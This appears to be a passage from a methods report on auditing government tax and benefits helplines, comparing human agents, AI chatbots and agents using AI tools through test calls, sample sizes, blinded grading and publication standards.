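B is the variance between questions and W is the variance among repeated answers to one question, with a for agents and c for the chatbot. C is the covariance between agents and the chatbot, which is higher when the same questions are hard for both. With a rho of 0.2 for agents and 0.8 for the chatbot, Ba is 0.048, Bc is 0.168, Wa is 0.192 and Wc is 0.042. If question difficulty for agents and for the chatbot has a moderate correlation of 0.5, C is about 0.045.

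| Contacts per question on each side | Questions | Calls to the helpline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 283 | 283 |
| 4 | 145 | 580 |
| 10 | 118 | 1,180 |

A test with more questions and fewer repeats of each needs far fewer calls, but experts must write and check an answer key for every question. Four contacts per question is a reasonable compromise and also shows whether the chatbot's answers vary. Extra chatbot sessions cost almost nothing, but they don't make up for having too few questions.

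### Account-specific questions, voice and waiting time

Test calls cannot cover most account-specific questions. For these, the auditor can randomly sample the helpline's recordings and, if the AI system can open callers' files, its conversation records. The same graders then check both samples against the files. The two groups of callers will differ, so the auditor should compare answers to the same type of question, such as those about missing payments. The results should also include the time spent proving the caller's identity. On the Canadian individual tax and benefits lines, this took an average of five minutes when agents asked personal questions and two minutes when callers received a code by telephone. A chatbot that cannot open files should get no score on these questions, rather than a zero, but the report should state what share of callers it cannot help.

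Scores based on transcripts may be too favourable to the telephone service, because callers have to remember what an agent said, while chatbot users can reread the reply. Comparing the chatbot with staff who type their replies would avoid this problem. According to *CRA's online chat services*, the Canada Revenue Agency offers both a generative chatbot and live chat with human agents. But the human chat is available only inside a taxpayer's online account, so the testers would need to be real taxpayers.

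Transcripts also don't record what people do with the advice, which was the weak point when members of the public used chatbots for medical decisions. A small add-on could test this by having ordinary people either listen to a call or read a chat, then say what they would do next.

The Canadian auditors' ordinary test calls took an average of 33 minutes to reach an agent. A chatbot replies in seconds, or sometimes in minutes. Combining speed and accuracy in one score requires deciding how many minutes a correct answer is worth, and a pensioner with a free afternoon and a parent on a lunch break would decide differently. The auditor should therefore publish separate figures for the accuracy rate, the waiting time and the share of attempts that ended in a correct answer.

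### Agents who use AI

Many agencies will give their staff an AI tool instead of replacing them, so the test needs a third arm in which staff use the tool. Its result can't be worked out from the other two. In the trial with benefits caseworkers, Gosciak and colleagues found almost no relationship between how accurate the caseworkers thought the chatbot was and how accurate it was (a correlation of 0.04). On the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points from an already poor 38 percent.

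Those caseworkers had the suggestion on screen, whereas an agent has to type a query while the caller waits, and may type it badly. The caseworkers took about as long per question with suggestions (37 seconds) as without (38 seconds), but a real agent's calls could get longer, as they did with the Boston expert system.

The IRS comparison was also poorly set up, because only the Boston site got the program. A better plan is to choose half the call sites at random to use the tool for six weeks while the others work without it, then swap. Test calls continue throughout, and the testers don't know which sites have the tool. The agency gives the schedule to the statisticians only after the graders have finished.

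Agents may remember what the tool taught them after they lose it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. The first six weeks offer a way to check for this, because the agents without the tool have not used it yet. The Canadian agency has only eight contact centres, too few for this plan, so it would have to assign teams or individual agents at random.

### The burden on a busy line

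A test of 580 calls is small for a national helpline but still takes time from real callers. If each call took 17 minutes with an agent, the Canadian auditors' average, the test would use about 167 hours of agents' time, enough to answer about 620 real calls. That is one in 17,000 of the calls that the agency's agents answered in 2024–25. The testers would spend about 480 hours, mostly on hold. A third arm of the same size would double both figures.

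Some lines are too overloaded for test calls, and reviewing recordings would be the decent choice for them. Hussein reported that the IRS answered 19 percent of calls to its line for victims of identity theft in the 2026 tax season. Those victims wait nearly two years for their cases to be resolved.

Test calls also deceive the agents. The ethics board at Boston University decided that the study of Medicare counsellors was not research on human participants, so the researchers did not need the counsellors' consent, but another board might decide differently. An agency can reduce the deception by telling staff in advance that test calls take place, without saying when. The auditor should not publish individual agents' results or give them to managers, because agents who fear discipline have more reason to try to spot test calls. Some places also restrict call recording. If the helpline already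 records its calls, the auditor can collect the recordings after testing ends.

### What the auditor should publish

AI developers have begun to agree on what a report of a human baseline should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks from AI models, but its requirements for human baselines apply just as well to tax advice. The helpline audits already meet several of them.

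| What the standard asks for | Helpline audits |
|---|---|
| Number of people tested | Rarely; they count calls, not agents |
| Their qualifications | Sometimes; GAO described the training of Medicare agents |
| How the testers recruited them | Largely; calls go to whichever agent answers |
| Statistics on human performance | Yes, often with margins of error |
| What resources people could use | Often; agents used their normal scripts, guides and software |
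| Differences between the human test and the AI test | Not in the Canadian audit of 2025, the only one to test both |

Under the standard, developers without a human baseline should also explain why a comparison would not be appropriate or feasible. Applying this rule to GOV.UK Chat would be useful, because the British government runs tax and benefits helplines whose staff could answer the same questions.

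The audits report timing unusually well. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for AI systems that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. The Canadian auditors, by contrast, published the average time their callers spent waiting, talking and on hold.

The auditor should also publish the scoring rule and the analysis plan before the first call. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical trials in which groups switch treatments, recommends that researchers report where they registered the trial and where readers can find the full plan and the data. If the IRS had published such a plan, readers could have seen that it added its category of "right" answers in 1989.

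### How close published studies have come

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have followed all eight steps. Three studies have tested people and AI systems on similar work and meet some of the conditions.

| Condition | Canadian audit, 2025 | Benefits caseworkers, 2026 | Drug advice service, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from real contacts | Not published | Based on mistakes in real cases | Yes |
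| Key fixed before testing | Not published | Yes | Apparently no key |
| Same questions for both | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Facts given only when asked | Not stated | No | No |
| Normal service on both sides | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI asked more than once | Apparently not | Not stated | No |
| Graders unaware of the source | Not stated | Not needed for multiple choice | Tried, but graders could tell |
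| Kinds of error reported separately | For staff only | No | Partly |

The drug advice study comes closest to comparing two services as people use them. It used the answers that the service's doctors had given to real enquirers, and the chatbot received the enquirers' original words. But a senior doctor approved every answer from the service, and the authors estimate that each took 30 to 120 minutes to prepare. A helpline agent has a few minutes and usually no one to check the answer. The service's lead over the chatbot is therefore little evidence of how a tax or benefits helpline would do, even against the same old version of ChatGPT.

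The caseworker study has the better answer key and more questions, but its multiple-choice format made the task easier for the chatbot. When Gosciak and colleagues asked the chatbot 89 of the questions again without the answer options, its accuracy was 76 percent, compared with 85 percent on the multiple-choice version. They didn't give the caseworkers the open-ended questions, so it isn't known how large the chatbot's lead would be on that version.
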